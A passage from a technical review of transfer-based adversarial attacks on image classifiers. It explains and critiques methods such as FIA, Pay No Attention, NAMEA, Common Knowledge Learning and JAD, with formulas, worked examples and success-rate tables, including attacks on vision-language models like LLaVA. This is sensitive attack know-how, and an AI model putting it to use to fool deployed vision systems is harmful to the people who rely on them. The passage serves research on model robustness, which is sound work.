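To find the weights, the attacker randomly masks parts of the original image many times, calculates the gradient of the class score for each masked copy and averages the results. The averaging is meant to remove gradients that are specific to the surrogate. Minimising the sum shrinks features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. Unlike Grad-CAM, FIA keeps a separate gradient for each position, so in the earlier two-channel example, channel 1's top-left value could receive a weight of zero.

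Several methods change only how the attacker finds the weights. Neuron Attribution-Based Attack (NAA) adds up gradients along a path of images instead of using masked copies. Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks whole patches of various sizes. Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) takes its weights from images produced during an attack and treats supporting and opposing features differently. The table shows success rates from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with means again calculated from their results.

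| Attack on ResNet-50 | Mean of three CNNs | ViT | Mean of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, no feature weights | 49.6% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 12.6% | 24.7% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 19.5% | 31.2% |
| RPA | 82.7% | 35.9% | 52.2% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 52.7% | 73.5% |

FIA helps against CNNs but hardly at all against transformers, and it is slightly worse than momentum on ViT. Changing the shape of the masks, as RPA does, almost triples FIA's success on ViT. The quality of the weights matters, but the gain may come more from averaging gradients over more varied inputs than from finding important regions. Attacks that transform the image and ignore feature importance also transfer well to transformers.

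FIA calculates its weights once, on the original image. He, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* that the weights become out of date as the attack changes the image. Their method recalculates the weights at every step and blends them with earlier ones, much as the momentum attack does with gradients. Wang and colleagues found that this method's attacks transferred substantially better than FIA's.

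### Letting the map set the size of the change

In the methods above, the map or the weights alter the loss, and therefore the direction in which pixels move. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, use the map for distance alone. The gradient of ResNet-50 decides whether each pixel value rises or falls, and class activation maps from three other CNNs decide how far it moves:

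x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + λ·α·w·M · sign(g).

Here g is the accumulated gradient, α is the basic step size, and M is the pixel's highest score across the three maps. The constants λ and w are 0.75 and 2 in the untargeted tests. With a basic step of one level, a pixel with M = 1 changes by 1.5 levels and a pixel with M = 0.2 changes by 0.3.

After ten steps, this attack beat VMI-FGSM, a stronger version of the momentum attack, by an average of 11.69 percentage points across 13 target models. But four of the 13 were its own surrogates, and it took larger steps in the regions the map highlighted. At either step size tested, ten ordinary steps can change a pixel by at most 10 of the 16 permitted levels, while a pixel with the top score can change by 50% more. The attack's lead was clearest in the first 20 steps, before VMI-FGSM began to catch up. The map seems to make the attack faster but may do little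 for its final success rate.

Their comparison at equal success rates is better evidence that location matters. When both attacks were set to succeed 71% of the time on average, the Euclidean length of the change was 13% smaller with the maps than with VMI-FGSM. Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, similarly found that changing the background was less useful than changing the main object. Their attack remained effective when they left the background untouched.

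Restricting an attack to important regions makes it less visible but does not automatically improve transfer. Because the maximum norm limits each pixel separately, the restriction can raise the success rate only if background changes would make the attack less effective on the target model, or if the attacker stops before using the whole budget.

The calculation is different when the attacker can lower the limit on some pixels to raise it on others. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues fix the average limit at 8 levels, guarantee each pixel 1.6 levels and share out the rest in proportion to a map. A pixel that scores three times the average can change by up to 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8 levels. Their attack changed LLaVA's description of an image in 55.4% of cases, compared with 46.0% for the best earlier method. Because some pixels can change by more than 8 levels, this result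 is hard to compare with those of attacks that keep every pixel within 8.

### Ignoring gradients that pass through attention

Pay No Attention, the main method of Wei and colleagues, starts from how a transformer's gradient splits in two. A head's output for the class token is the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all positions, where vⱼ is the value vector. A change to the image can alter this output in two ways, by changing the values or by changing the weights:

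Δ(Σ aⱼvⱼ) ≈ Σ aⱼ·Δvⱼ + Σ vⱼ·Δaⱼ.

The attack discards the second sum. It runs the image through the network as usual, but treats the attention weights as constants when it calculates the gradient.

Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.6 and, for simplicity, a single value of 2, and that raising one pixel by one level increases the value by 0.1 and lowers the weight by 0.05. The output changes by about 0.6 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.04, but Pay No Attention counts only the first part, +0.06. If the attack needs a higher output, it will raise the pixel, which is the wrong direction for the surrogate. The method ignores the change in weight because another transformer's weights may respond quite differently to the same pixel, while its values are more likely to respond similarly. Wei and colleagues also argue that ignoring these changes makes the patches of the perturbation depend less on one another,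 which earlier work had linked to better transfer.

The test used 2,000 images, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 levels and ten attack steps. The surrogate's 12 attention layers were divided into three groups of four, and all eight combinations of keeping or discarding each group's attention gradients were tried. The attack succeeded less often on other models as more groups kept their gradients.

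The full attack has two further parts. PatchOut updates a random selection of 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and an extra term in the objective rewards a larger total change. The ablation, in which they switched the parts on and off, gave these success rates:

| Parts used | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain iteration) | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| PatchOut only | 34.9% | 12.6% |
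| Extra term only | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| Pay No Attention only | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| PatchOut and extra term | 48.8% | 24.6% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% |

Pay No Attention is the most useful single part. Alone, it adds 15.5 points to the success rate on transformers, or 12.6 if measured from the starting rate of 29.9% given elsewhere in the paper. It still adds 10 points on transformers and almost 12 on CNNs when combined with the other two parts. However, plain iteration is a weak baseline. Rewarding a larger change raises its success on transformers by 11 points, so it was evidently not using the budget well. When Wei and colleagues started from momentum instead, all three parts together raised the rate on transformers from 49.1% to 59.7%, a third of the gain they produced over plain iteration.

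Adaptive token tuning, which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces the influence of attention without removing it. According to Wang and colleagues, the method rescales the gradient in each layer so that its size varies less, drops patches using a mask based on the image's content, and reduces the gradients of individual tokens to weaken the effect of attention.

In their benchmark, with ViT as the surrogate, adaptive token tuning fooled four CNNs in 70.1% of cases on average and three other transformers in 75.0%, compared with 58.3% and 59.6% for Pay No Attention with PatchOut. The advantage is consistent, but the benchmark tests the three adjustments only together. The gain could come from keeping part of the attention gradient, from steadier gradients across the layers or from a better choice of patches.

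### Using the regions that a model ignores

Zou and colleagues instead conclude from their masking test that if a CNN's attention and a transformer's fall on different parts of an image, the parts that have little effect on one model's output may be important to the other's. Their attack, NAMEA, uses two small transformers and two CNNs as surrogates and calculates two gradients for each surrogate it selects.

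The first is an ordinary gradient on the whole image. They call this the attention step, although it masks nothing. For the second, the attack calculates the surrogate's Grad-CAM map, replaces every region that scores at least 0.6 with random noise and takes the gradient on what remains. With its usual evidence gone, the surrogate has to classify the image from regions it would normally neglect. The attack repeats both calculations 16 times, switching between surrogates, and then combines the results:

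g = g₁ + g₂ · (1 − M),

where M is 1 in the high-scoring regions and 0 elsewhere. The important regions keep their ordinary gradient, and the rest of the image receives the sum of both.

In the ablation, removing the masked gradient lowered the average success rate on nine transformers and eight CNNs by 9.2 points. Removing the ordinary gradient lowered it by 7.4 points, and removing a separate rescaling of the gradients lowered it by 2. A second gradient could help merely because it comes from an altered copy of the image, so the neglected regions were also compared with random patches, the high-scoring regions, and copies with shuffled and rotated blocks. None of these alternatives worked as well.

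The size of the benefit depends on the underlying attack. With a budget of 8/255 and plain iteration, NAMEA fooled the transformers 46.7% of the time and the CNNs 51.0%, compared with 32.6% and 38.7% for SMER. When both used momentum and random resizing, NAMEA reached 77.5% and 83.7%, compared with 72.1% and 78.5% for SMER, so its lead shrank from about 13 points to about 5. Random resizing probably supplies some of the same variety.

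### Where to change the image and which gradients to trust

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the word "attention" for separate decisions. Xia and colleagues use a map to choose which pixels to change most. Pay No Attention affects the direction of the changes and does not choose pixels. It keeps the attention weights, which still scale the gradient that reaches each patch through the values, and discards only the information about how to change those weights. An attacker could therefore use class-token attention to choose the pixels and Pay No Attention to choose the direction in which to change each one.

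The attack by Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Pay No Attention, because its objective rewards moving the surrogate's map. If a transformer's attention responds to small changes in ways that other models do not share, much of that effort is wasted. The attack's very low success rate on transformers is consistent with this. But a CNN has no attention weights to hold constant, so Pay No Attention's results don't show whether shifting a Grad-CAM map is worthwhile on a CNN.

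NAMEA also concerns where to change an image. It keeps the ordinary gradient in the important regions and performs worse without it, so it does not show that attackers should avoid those regions. Its results count against relying on one model's attention map to rule out the rest of the image, particularly when the target may belong to the other architecture family.

Whether to trust attention gradients also depends on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues added Pay No Attention, which discards these gradients, to an existing attack on image-and-language models, using a CLIP encoder as the surrogate. The attack's success rate fell from 41.8% to 22.6% against LLaVA, but only from 24.2% to 22.6% against Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that methods designed for classifiers mainly disturb the class token, while image-and-language models use the individual patches.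 But LLaVA also uses a version of this CLIP encoder, so the discarded gradients were probably close to LLaVA's own.

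## Training one surrogate to imitate several architectures

An attacker can train a single student network to imitate several teachers with different architectures, then attack the student alone. The attacker then does most of the computation once, during training, instead of running a whole ensemble for every image. This training needs no contact with the target. The attacker can also distill the target itself, but that uses up queries. How good a surrogate the student becomes depends partly on what it learns to copy from its teachers.

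### Outputs, gradients and attention maps

The usual choice is the teacher's class probabilities. If the teacher gives class k the probability pₖ and the student gives it qₖ, a common loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ),

which is zero only when the two agree on every class. The divergence is not symmetric, and the order matters when several teachers disagree. With the teacher's probabilities first, as here, the best student gives each class the mean of the teachers' probabilities. With the student's first, it gives their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, which leans towards the most confident teacher. Suppose there are two classes, and two teachers give the correct one 99% and 50%. The best student then gives it 74.5% with the teacher first and about 91% with the student first.

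A transfer attack depends on the direction in which the loss rises, and matching outputs does not guarantee a match there. A student could reproduce a teacher's probabilities on every training image and still have a loss that rises in a different direction around each one. A more direct approach is to penalise the difference between their input gradients,

‖∇ₓL_S(x, y) − ∇ₓL_T(x, y)‖₂²,

where L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses. If this were zero for every possible image, the two losses would differ only by a constant, and a gradient attack would produce the same adversarial image on either network. Training takes longer, because the student's input gradient itself depends on the student's weights. Each update therefore needs second derivatives and an extra backward pass.

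Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, treat the input gradient as one kind of attention map, since a large gradient at a pixel means that the output is sensitive to it. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) also describes gradient matching as a case of attention matching. The other kind of map that Zagoruyko and Komodakis propose comes from a hidden layer's activations. It squares every value and adds up the channels,

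Q[i,j] = Σₖ Aₖ[i,j]²,

then divides the result by its Euclidean length, so that only the pattern counts and not the overall strength. The student minimises

L_S + (β/2) Σₗ ‖Q_S,ₗ/‖Q_S,ₗ‖₂ − Q_T,ₗ/‖Q_T,ₗ‖₂‖₂,

where l runs over the chosen pairs of layers and β sets how much the maps count. This is attention transfer in its original form.

In the Grad-CAM example, the layer's two channels held 4, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 3. The layer's activation map is 16, 4, 1, 9, or about 0.85, 0.21, 0.05, 0.48 after normalisation. The bottom-right corner has the second-highest value here, but Grad-CAM gave it zero because channel 2 counts against the class. An activation map shows where a layer responds strongly, regardless of which class the response favours.

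Zagoruyko and Komodakis wanted to make small networks more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer student's error fell from 8.77% to 7.93% when it copied the attention maps of a wider teacher, but only to 8.51% when it copied the full activations. Copying output probabilities lowered it further, to 7.41%. On ImageNet, the maps cut ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%, while output distillation did not help. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with a simpler network, gradient matching lowered the error from 13.5% to 12.1%, and activation maps lowered it to 11.2%. All of these networks were CNNs, and the experiments did not include any attacks.

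### Matching layers across architectures

To train the surrogate to copy one of the teacher's hidden layers, the attacker has to pair that layer with one in the surrogate. This is easy between two ResNets because both have the same sequence of stages with the same grid sizes. With attention maps, the paired layers can also have different numbers of channels, since each map sums over the channels, and the attacker can enlarge a smaller grid to match a larger one.

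The harder problem is deciding which layers correspond across architectures. A CNN's feature grid shrinks in stages, while a standard vision transformer keeps the same patch grid throughout, so a given layer of ResNet-50 may have no transformer counterpart. A CNN student also has no attention weights to match to a transformer's.

Output probabilities and input gradients avoid this problem because they have the same shape for any two classifiers with the same classes and image size, even if their internal layers differ.

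### Common Knowledge Learning

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, built a surrogate from just these two signals. They first measured the KL divergence between the outputs of pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Attacks tended to transfer less well between classifiers whose outputs differed more, and outputs usually differed more between architecture families than within one. They conclude that inconsistent outputs cause poor transfer, but the classifiers' use of different features could cause both.

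Their four teachers are two CNNs (ResNet-50 and Inception-v3), the transformer Swin-T and the attention-free MLP-Mixer. The student can have any architecture, and ResNet-18 is their main example. It minimises

Σᵢ KL(S(x)‖Tᵢ(x)) + λ · ‖∇ₓL_S − d(x)‖₂²,

where S(x) and Tᵢ(x) are the probabilities from the student and teacher i, λ is 500, and d(x) combines the four teachers' input gradients.

Adding the teachers' gradients can give a direction that lowers one teacher's loss, when the attacker wants to raise them all. For example, suppose two teachers have gradients g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) over two pixels. Their sum is (3, 1), and its inner product with g₂ is −3 + 1 = −2, so a small step along the sum lowers the second teacher's loss.

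Yang and colleagues use a projection from research on multi-task learning. When two gradients have a negative inner product, they replace

gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / gⱼ·gⱼ) gⱼ,

which removes the part of gᵢ that opposes gⱼ. In the example, g₁·g₂ is −4. The first gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the second becomes (−1, 1) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), whose inner products with the original gradients are 8 and 1, so a small step along it raises both losses. The price is a smaller effect on the first teacher, where the inner product was 12 before the projection. With more than two teachers, removing one conflict can bring back another, so the total is not guaranteed to suit all of them.

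### What the student gains from each signal

The main test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 30 attack steps. With DI, a momentum attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step, adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the transformer ViT-S in 42.73% of cases. Those made on the ResNet-18 student fooled it in 73.56%, although ViT-S was not one of the teachers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report almost the same figures, 43.00% and 73.51%, in an expanded journal version with the same title.

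These success rates are 1 minus the target's accuracy, and ViT-S classifies only 78.74% of the unaltered images correctly. About 21 points of each rate are therefore errors that would occur without any attack. If we assume that the attacks correct none of those errors, attacks made with the ordinary network fool ViT-S on about 28% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and those made with the student fool it on 66%. Excluding the existing errors therefore makes the student's relative gain larger. However, ViT-S is a weak classifier, much less accurate than the pre-trained transformers that an attacker would probably meet.

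The ablation used the simpler momentum attack, again from ResNet-18. Swin-T was a teacher, while VGG-16 (a CNN) and ViT-S were not.

| Training of the ResNet-18 surrogate | VGG-16 | Swin-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.73% | 45.99% | 37.16% |
| Teachers' outputs only | 86.90% | 78.85% | 59.93% |
| Outputs and averaged gradients | 87.65% | 81.36% | 61.50% |
| Outputs and projected gradients | 87.66% | 82.02% | 62.14% |

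Imitating outputs accounts for 22.8 of the 25 points gained on ViT-S, and gradient matching adds the other 2.2. Projection improves on plain averaging by 0.64 points, a difference that could easily come from retraining the student with a different random start. In the preprint, an even cruder rule than averaging, taking the largest of the teachers' gradients, reached 61.94%. The conflicts that projection removes are apparently either rare or unimportant here.

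This is a little surprising, since transfer depends on gradient alignment. Perhaps a student trained on 50,000 images for up to 600 passes already picks up much of the teachers' gradients from their outputs. The student may also be unable to match those gradients closely, however heavily the loss weights them. The average success rate over nine targets was lower at λ = 1,000 than at λ = 500.

The choice of student also matters. With momentum, a Swin-T student with the same four teachers fooled the CNN DenseNet-121 in only 27.64% of cases, while the ResNet-18 student fooled it in 88.37%. Both did better than their ordinarily trained versions, which scored 17.23% and 74.75%, but the output loss evidently leaves much of the difference between the two architectures. On CIFAR-100, distillation reduced the Swin-T surrogate's success on ViT-S from 73.62% to 68.71%. A transformer that learns partly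 from CNNs may lose some of what it shared with other transformers.

Targeted attacks remain difficult. The ResNet-18 student raised their success rate against ViT-S from 9.91% to 33.70% on CIFAR-10, but only from 2.60% to 5.99% on CIFAR-100.

In a test on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, Yang and colleagues used only images that every target classified correctly, so ordinary errors did not count as successes. With ResNet-50 and ViT-S as teachers, the momentum attack's average success rate on three unseen networks rose from 27.73% to 57.57%, though none of the three was a transformer. The success rate on ViT-S itself rose from 19.0% to 80.9%, but this is weak evidence of transfer to an unknown model because ViT-S was one of the teachers.

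### Choosing the teachers

Yang and colleagues also compared three sets of teachers, with ResNet-18 as the student and momentum as the attack. Asterisks in the table mark targets that were also teachers.

| Teachers | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvMixer | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.67% | 74.75% | 58.22% | 45.99% |
| Four CNNs | 79.72%* | 81.87% | 67.90% | 51.13% |
| Two CNNs, Swin-T and MLP-Mixer | 86.30%* | 88.37% | 81.71% | 82.02%* |
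| Swin-T, MLP-Mixer, ConvMixer and ViT-S | 78.80% | 82.80% | 89.80%* | 91.40%* |

DenseNet-121 gives the fairest comparison because none of the teacher sets includes it. The mixed set beats each of the other two by about 6 points on that model. ConvMixer, which applies convolutions to patches, is in neither the four-CNN set nor the mixed set, and the mixed set beats the four-CNN set on it by almost 14 points.

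Four CNN teachers added only 5 points on Swin-T, so the benefit on transformers requires a teacher that resembles the target in some relevant way. It does not come from distillation alone, for example from the smoother training labels that teachers provide. Unexpectedly, the four CNNs were no better than the four other teachers when the target was DenseNet-121. The student is already a CNN, so more CNN teachers may add little.

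### One student compared with an ensemble

Yang and colleagues also attacked the four teachers together, averaging the teachers' outputs and running the momentum attack on the combination. For 10,000 images, this took 1,175 seconds on one graphics card, while attacking the ResNet-18 student took 41 seconds.

The ensemble fooled the four unseen networks in 76.1% of cases on average, compared with 80.0% for the student. Its success rate was 14 points lower than the student's on DenseNet-121 but 6 points higher on ConvMixer. The ensemble was probably not very strong, because it fooled ResNet-50, which it could attack directly, in only 84.14% of cases, though it fooled Swin-T and MLP-Mixer almost every time. The plain ensemble that Cao and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

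The speed comparison also leaves out training. Yang and colleagues estimate that distillation from N teachers takes about N + 1 times as much computation as training one network normally, or five times as much with the four teachers used here. Distillation makes sense for an attacker who plans to alter many images, or who can download a student that someone else trained.

In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) made a similar comparison with two teachers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, a ResNet-18 student and GoogLeNet as the target. Their student learned from the correct labels as well as the teachers, using the loss

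α · L_hard + (1 − α) · L_soft,

where L_hard is the ordinary classification loss and L_soft is the KL divergence from the teacher. In one version the student switched teachers every four passes through the training data, and in the other it learned from both at once.

On CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps, adversarial images generated with the student that switched teachers fooled GoogLeNet in 95% of cases, compared with 96% for images generated with an ensemble of the two teachers. Generating the 10,000 images took 33 seconds with the student and 201 seconds with the ensemble. With a single gradient-sign step, the student did better than the ensemble, at 86% against 77%.

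Every model in this study is a CNN, so the result doesn't show whether the attack transfers to transformers. ResNet-50 alone reached 93% with PGD, which left little room for improvement. It also took only 70 seconds, so some of the student's speed comes from being a small network. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 levels out of 255. Some pixels must have changed by at least that much, which is three times the limit that Yang and colleagues used. The 95% result came from the best of 16 combinations of settings, chosen by their results on GoogLeNet, and the others ranged from 83% to 94%. An attacker without access to the target could not have chosen the best combination this way.

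The ablation by Pradhan and colleagues is more informative about how to train a surrogate. Softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature of 5 instead of 1 left the student's accuracy about the same, between 87% and 91%, but lowered PGD success by 3 to 10 points in the main set of runs. A temperature that works well for compressing a classifier may therefore work poorly for training a surrogate. They suggest that heavy softening hides the decision boundaries that the attack needs. They also say that training on the correct labels improves transfer, but this is less clear, since adding the labels changed PGD success by between −2 and +1 points in the same runs.

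### What copied attention carries

None of these attacks copies attention. A transformer's attention head outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ, the sum of the values vⱼ weighted by the attention weights aⱼ. Attention transfer between transformers usually trains the student to match the teacher's weights in every layer and head, while the student learns the values on its own.

A student can copy a teacher's attention weights exactly and still have opposite gradients. Suppose both networks give a patch a weight of 0.6, and increasing some pixel by one level raises the teacher's value for that patch by 0.1 but lowers the student's by 0.1. If the weights stay constant, the teacher's output changes by +0.06 and the student's by −0.06. If both networks use this output in the same way, an attack on the student will move the pixel in the wrong direction for the teacher.

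*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) measured how closely students copy a teacher's attention and what else transfers with it. The teacher was a small vision transformer trained without labels on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Students with the same architecture either started from random weights and copied the teacher's attention, or started from the teacher's weights and were fine-tuned as classifiers. On new images, the copying was nearly perfect, with an average KL divergence from the teacher's attention of 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students. The copied maps had settled by about the 24th of 300 passes through the data.

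Ponnock measured robustness by dividing each student's accuracy on four sets of unusual images, such as sketches and difficult photographs, by its ordinary accuracy. If training stopped when ordinary accuracy levelled off, the copying students trailed the fine-tuned ones by 1.8 to 5.8 points on this ratio. With the full 300 passes, the gap fell to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and for two of the three pairs it was below the 1-point threshold set in advance. The attention maps hardly changed during the extra training.

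Ponnock then changed the attention directly, adding a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. The strongest penalty shifted this variation between patches by half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned students, with no detectable effect on robustness. Ponnock concludes that robustness lies in the features the student learns, not in the attention pattern. However, Ponnock reached this conclusion by elimination, without measuring the features, and the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of a few points.

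Students with copied attention still did better after full training. They scored 49% on the robustness ratio, compared with 42% for students trained from random weights without a teacher, and their ordinary accuracy was about 3 points higher. The maps seem to help a student learn good features without containing those features.

Ponnock's results give a reason to doubt that matching maps is enough to align two networks' gradients, but they do not measure whether it does, because Ponnock did not test adversarial attacks.

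Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* that even the benefit to accuracy depends on architecture. They transferred attention from 20 pre-trained transformers in 11 families to standard vision transformers of the same size. Seven families improved the student's ImageNet accuracy, by up to 13.9 points. The other four (CLIP, BEiTv2 and two versions of DINOv2) made it worse than training without a teacher, by up to 5.1 points. Training five times as long did not help.

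All four failing families contain small components that the standard student lacks, such as learned scaling factors, an extra normalisation layer or a term for the relative positions of patches. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, the transfer worked. For a small DINOv2 teacher, the effect of distilling attention changed from −1.5 points to +10.2. Without a teacher, the added components lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. For BEiTv2, the student needed two of the components together.

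The students that lacked the components matched their teachers' attention almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three, from which an attacker would most naturally take a map. Neither leaving those layers out of the training nor giving them more weight solved the problem. How well a teacher's map picked out the main object also did not predict whether the teacher would succeed. A DINOv2 teacher that failed scored 69.8% on a localisation test, while a successful one from another family, DeiT, scored 51.6%.

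Copying the teacher's features was less sensitive to the mismatch than copying its attention. With a larger DINOv2 teacher and a standard student, copying features raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while copying attention lowered it by 2.3. Once the student had the missing components, copying attention raised accuracy by 9.5 points and copying features by 5.1. Qin and colleagues tested only transfer between transformers, where the student has the same layers and heads as the teacher and lacks a component or two, which is a much smaller difference than that between a CNN and a transformer.

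## Combining convolutional and transformer attention into one training signal

JAD also does most of its computation in advance, but its student is an image generator, not a classifier. Its teachers, VGG-16 (a CNN) and ViT-Base (a vision transformer), supply adversarial images for the generator to imitate and attention maps that mark the regions each teacher relies on. Li and colleagues combine the maps into one joint attention map and train the generator to follow it, on the theory that it marks regions where both architectures are vulnerable.

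The formulas below come from the preprint that Li and colleagues posted in September 2025. *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* accepted the paper in 2026. The journal abstract adds one word to the preprint's and makes the same claim about shared regions. It contains no formulas, so the journal version may have corrected some of the problems described here.

### Adversarial pairs and layer maps

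Li and colleagues start from labelled images and attack both teachers with white-box access, making one adversarial version of each image on VGG-16 and another on ViT-Base. They mention both PGD and the momentum attack when describing the method, but only the momentum attack when describing the experiments.

Each counterpart is made from one teacher alone, so this step does not select for images that fool both. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adversarial images made on a CNN with the momentum method usually failed to fool transformers, so many of the VGG-16 images probably do not fool ViT-Base. Any benefit from combining the architectures must come from training on both sets of images or from the attention maps.

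The maps are Grad-CAM for VGG-16 and class-token attention for ViT-Base. Li and colleagues take maps from several layers, enlarge them to the same grid and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. They then add up each teacher's maps, giving more weight to deeper layers. With L layers, the weight of layer i is

wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L).

Three layers would have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With all 12 layers of ViT-Base, the last layer would have a weight of 12/78, or about 15%, and the last four together would have 54%. Elsewhere the paper describes the transformer's map as coming from the final layer only, which would give that layer all the weight. Deeper layers are closer to the prediction, but their scores show less precisely which pixels matter.

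Grad-CAM has a similar problem with VGG-16. Averaging gradients across positions is harmless in a ResNet's last convolutional layer, but the standard VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which treat each position differently. Even the map from VGG-16's last convolutional layer can therefore give a high score to a position where a small change would have no effect.

Suppose an image has four patches and each teacher supplies maps from two layers. The earlier layer has a weight of 1/3 and the later layer 2/3.

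| Teacher | Earlier layer | Later layer | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| ViT-Base | 1, 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.4, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |

Both VGG-16 layers peak on the first patch, so their sum still reaches 1. The transformer's layers peak on different patches, so their sum reaches only 0.8 and has no zeros.

### Fusing the maps by mean intensity

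The weight of each teacher depends on the mean of its combined map. If s_C and s_V are the means of the CNN's map A_C and the transformer's map A_V, the joint attention map is

A_T = (s_C·A_C + s_V·A_V) / (s_C + s_V).

In the example, the CNN's mean is 0.3 and the transformer's is 0.5, so their weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The first patch scores 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the joint map is 0.75, 0.575, 0.25, 0.125.

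Li and colleagues rescale every layer's map to the same range before taking its mean, so the mean mostly measures how widely the high values spread, though they describe it as a measure of response strength. A vague map therefore has a higher mean than one that picks out a single small region, and so counts for more.

The vaguer map gets more weight and also has larger values on average, so its share of the joint map is even larger than its weight. In the example, the transformer has 62.5% of the weight but supplies 74% of the joint map's total. The imbalance would be greater if the CNN map had a mean of 0.05 and the transformer map consisted of random values between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The random map would then have 91% of the weight and supply 99% of the total. A real transformer map is unlikely to be pure noise, but this weighting would not reduce its influence if it were.

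Dividing each map by its own total before averaging would give both teachers an equal share. Li and colleagues do not report testing equal weights, so it is unclear whether their rule helps.

### An average and not an intersection

Li and colleagues say the joint map lets the generator focus on regions that are sensitive in both architectures, but an average does not do this. The third patch scores 0.25 in the joint map although the CNN gives it zero. The second scores 0.575 although the CNN gives it only 0.2, because more than half of its joint score comes from the transformer's 0.8. Taking the lower of the two scores for each patch would be closer to an intersection and would give a map of 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0. The last two patches would then make up none of the total, compared with 22% in the joint map.

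One of the paper's illustrations shows the same thing. For a photograph of a dog, VGG-16's map covers a small part of the face, while the joint map also covers the eyes, ears and outline of the face. The paper presents this wider coverage as a better understanding of the dog. The wider coverage may be useful, but an intersection of the two networks' maps could not be wider than the CNN's map alone.

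They also give a rationale that fits an average better. They compare the CNN to a sniper who sees fine detail and the transformer to a spotter who sees the whole scene. By this reasoning, the two maps are useful because they differ, and the generator should attend to everything that either map highlights. This aim is coherent, but it differs from finding shared weak points.

JAD's formal hypothesis is that the two teachers' loss gradients have a non-empty intersection. This is undefined as written, because gradients are vectors, not sets of pixels. If it means that some pixels affect both losses, it is almost certainly true, since nearly every pixel affects both at least slightly. A useful version would need to specify how large the shared region is and how strongly both models respond there.

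Zou and colleagues found that attention areas differ sharply between CNNs and transformers. But when they used noise to cover the region ResNet-18 attended to most, they were surprised to see much more overlap, including between the two families. This suggests that some of the shared evidence lies outside a CNN's most important region. It could also just mean that the models had fewer regions left to attend to.

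Other attacks do test for agreement between models, using gradients instead of attention maps. One method in *TREND* (2020) changes a pixel only if every model's gradient has the same sign there, and another follows the average gradient. *TREND* warns that one model's gradient can dominate the average, much as the vaguer attention map can dominate JAD's average.

Requiring the surrogates to agree can also discard too much. In the earlier two-pixel example, surrogates B and C had gradients of (0.04, −0.03) and (−0.01, 0.05). Their signs differ on both pixels, so the unanimous rule would leave the image unchanged. Following the summed gradient, however, raised the target's loss to within 6% of the white-box maximum.

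*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a less strict test in its ensemble attack, AdaEA. At each pixel, AdaEA treats a model's red, green and blue gradients as a vector and computes its cosine with the other models' vectors. If the average cosine is −0.3 or lower, the attack drops that pixel's gradient from the current step. For example, the vectors (0.03, 0.01, 0) and (−0.02, −0.02, 0.01) have a cosine of −0.84, so the attack would drop the gradient at that pixel. It keeps unrelated gradients, which have a cosine near zero.

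AdaEA also tests each surrogate's gradient on the other surrogates and gives more weight to those that transfer well. In Zou and colleagues' tests with plain iteration, it fooled transformers in 30.8% of cases and CNNs in 41.6%, compared with 20.3% and 27.6% for an ordinary ensemble. These figures do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the weighting, but they suggest that it is worth measuring how well two models' gradients work together, which JAD's fusion rule does not do.

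### Learning adversarial encodings

The training objective has four terms:

L_total = L_denoise + λ_attn·L_attn + λ_pert·L_pert + λ_reg·L_reg,

where the three λ values set how much the attention-related terms count. The first term is the usual loss for a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate data by removing noise. JAD applies it to a compressed encoding of the image. If z_adv is the encoding of an adversarial image and n is random noise, the network receives

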